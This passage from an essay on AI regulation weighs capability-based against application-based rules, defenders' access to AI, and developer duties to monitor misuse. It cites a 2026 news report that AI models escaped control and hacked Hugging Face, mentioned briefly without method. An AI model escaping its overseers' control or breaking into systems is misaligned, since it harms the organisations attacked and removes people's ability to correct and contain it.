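Restricting everyone according to capability alone is simpler, but it hinders defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to respond to the intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who concluded that every defender everywhere should have broad access to AI. That goes too far if it includes everyone who merely claims to be a defender, but the case shows that a rule based only on what a model can do will sometimes prevent victims from using AI to defend themselves.

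The law needs the concepts of both capability and application. Criminal law deals with applications, since a court has to decide whether a particular person broke into a particular system without permission. Capability works better as a trigger for a developer's duties, such as testing and reporting, because those duties have to begin before anyone has committed a crime.

Deciding who should pay when a criminal misuses a lawful model is harder. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers should morally bear some of the cost to society, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but they see no legal way to enforce this. As a start, they suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. This rule would not cover a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.
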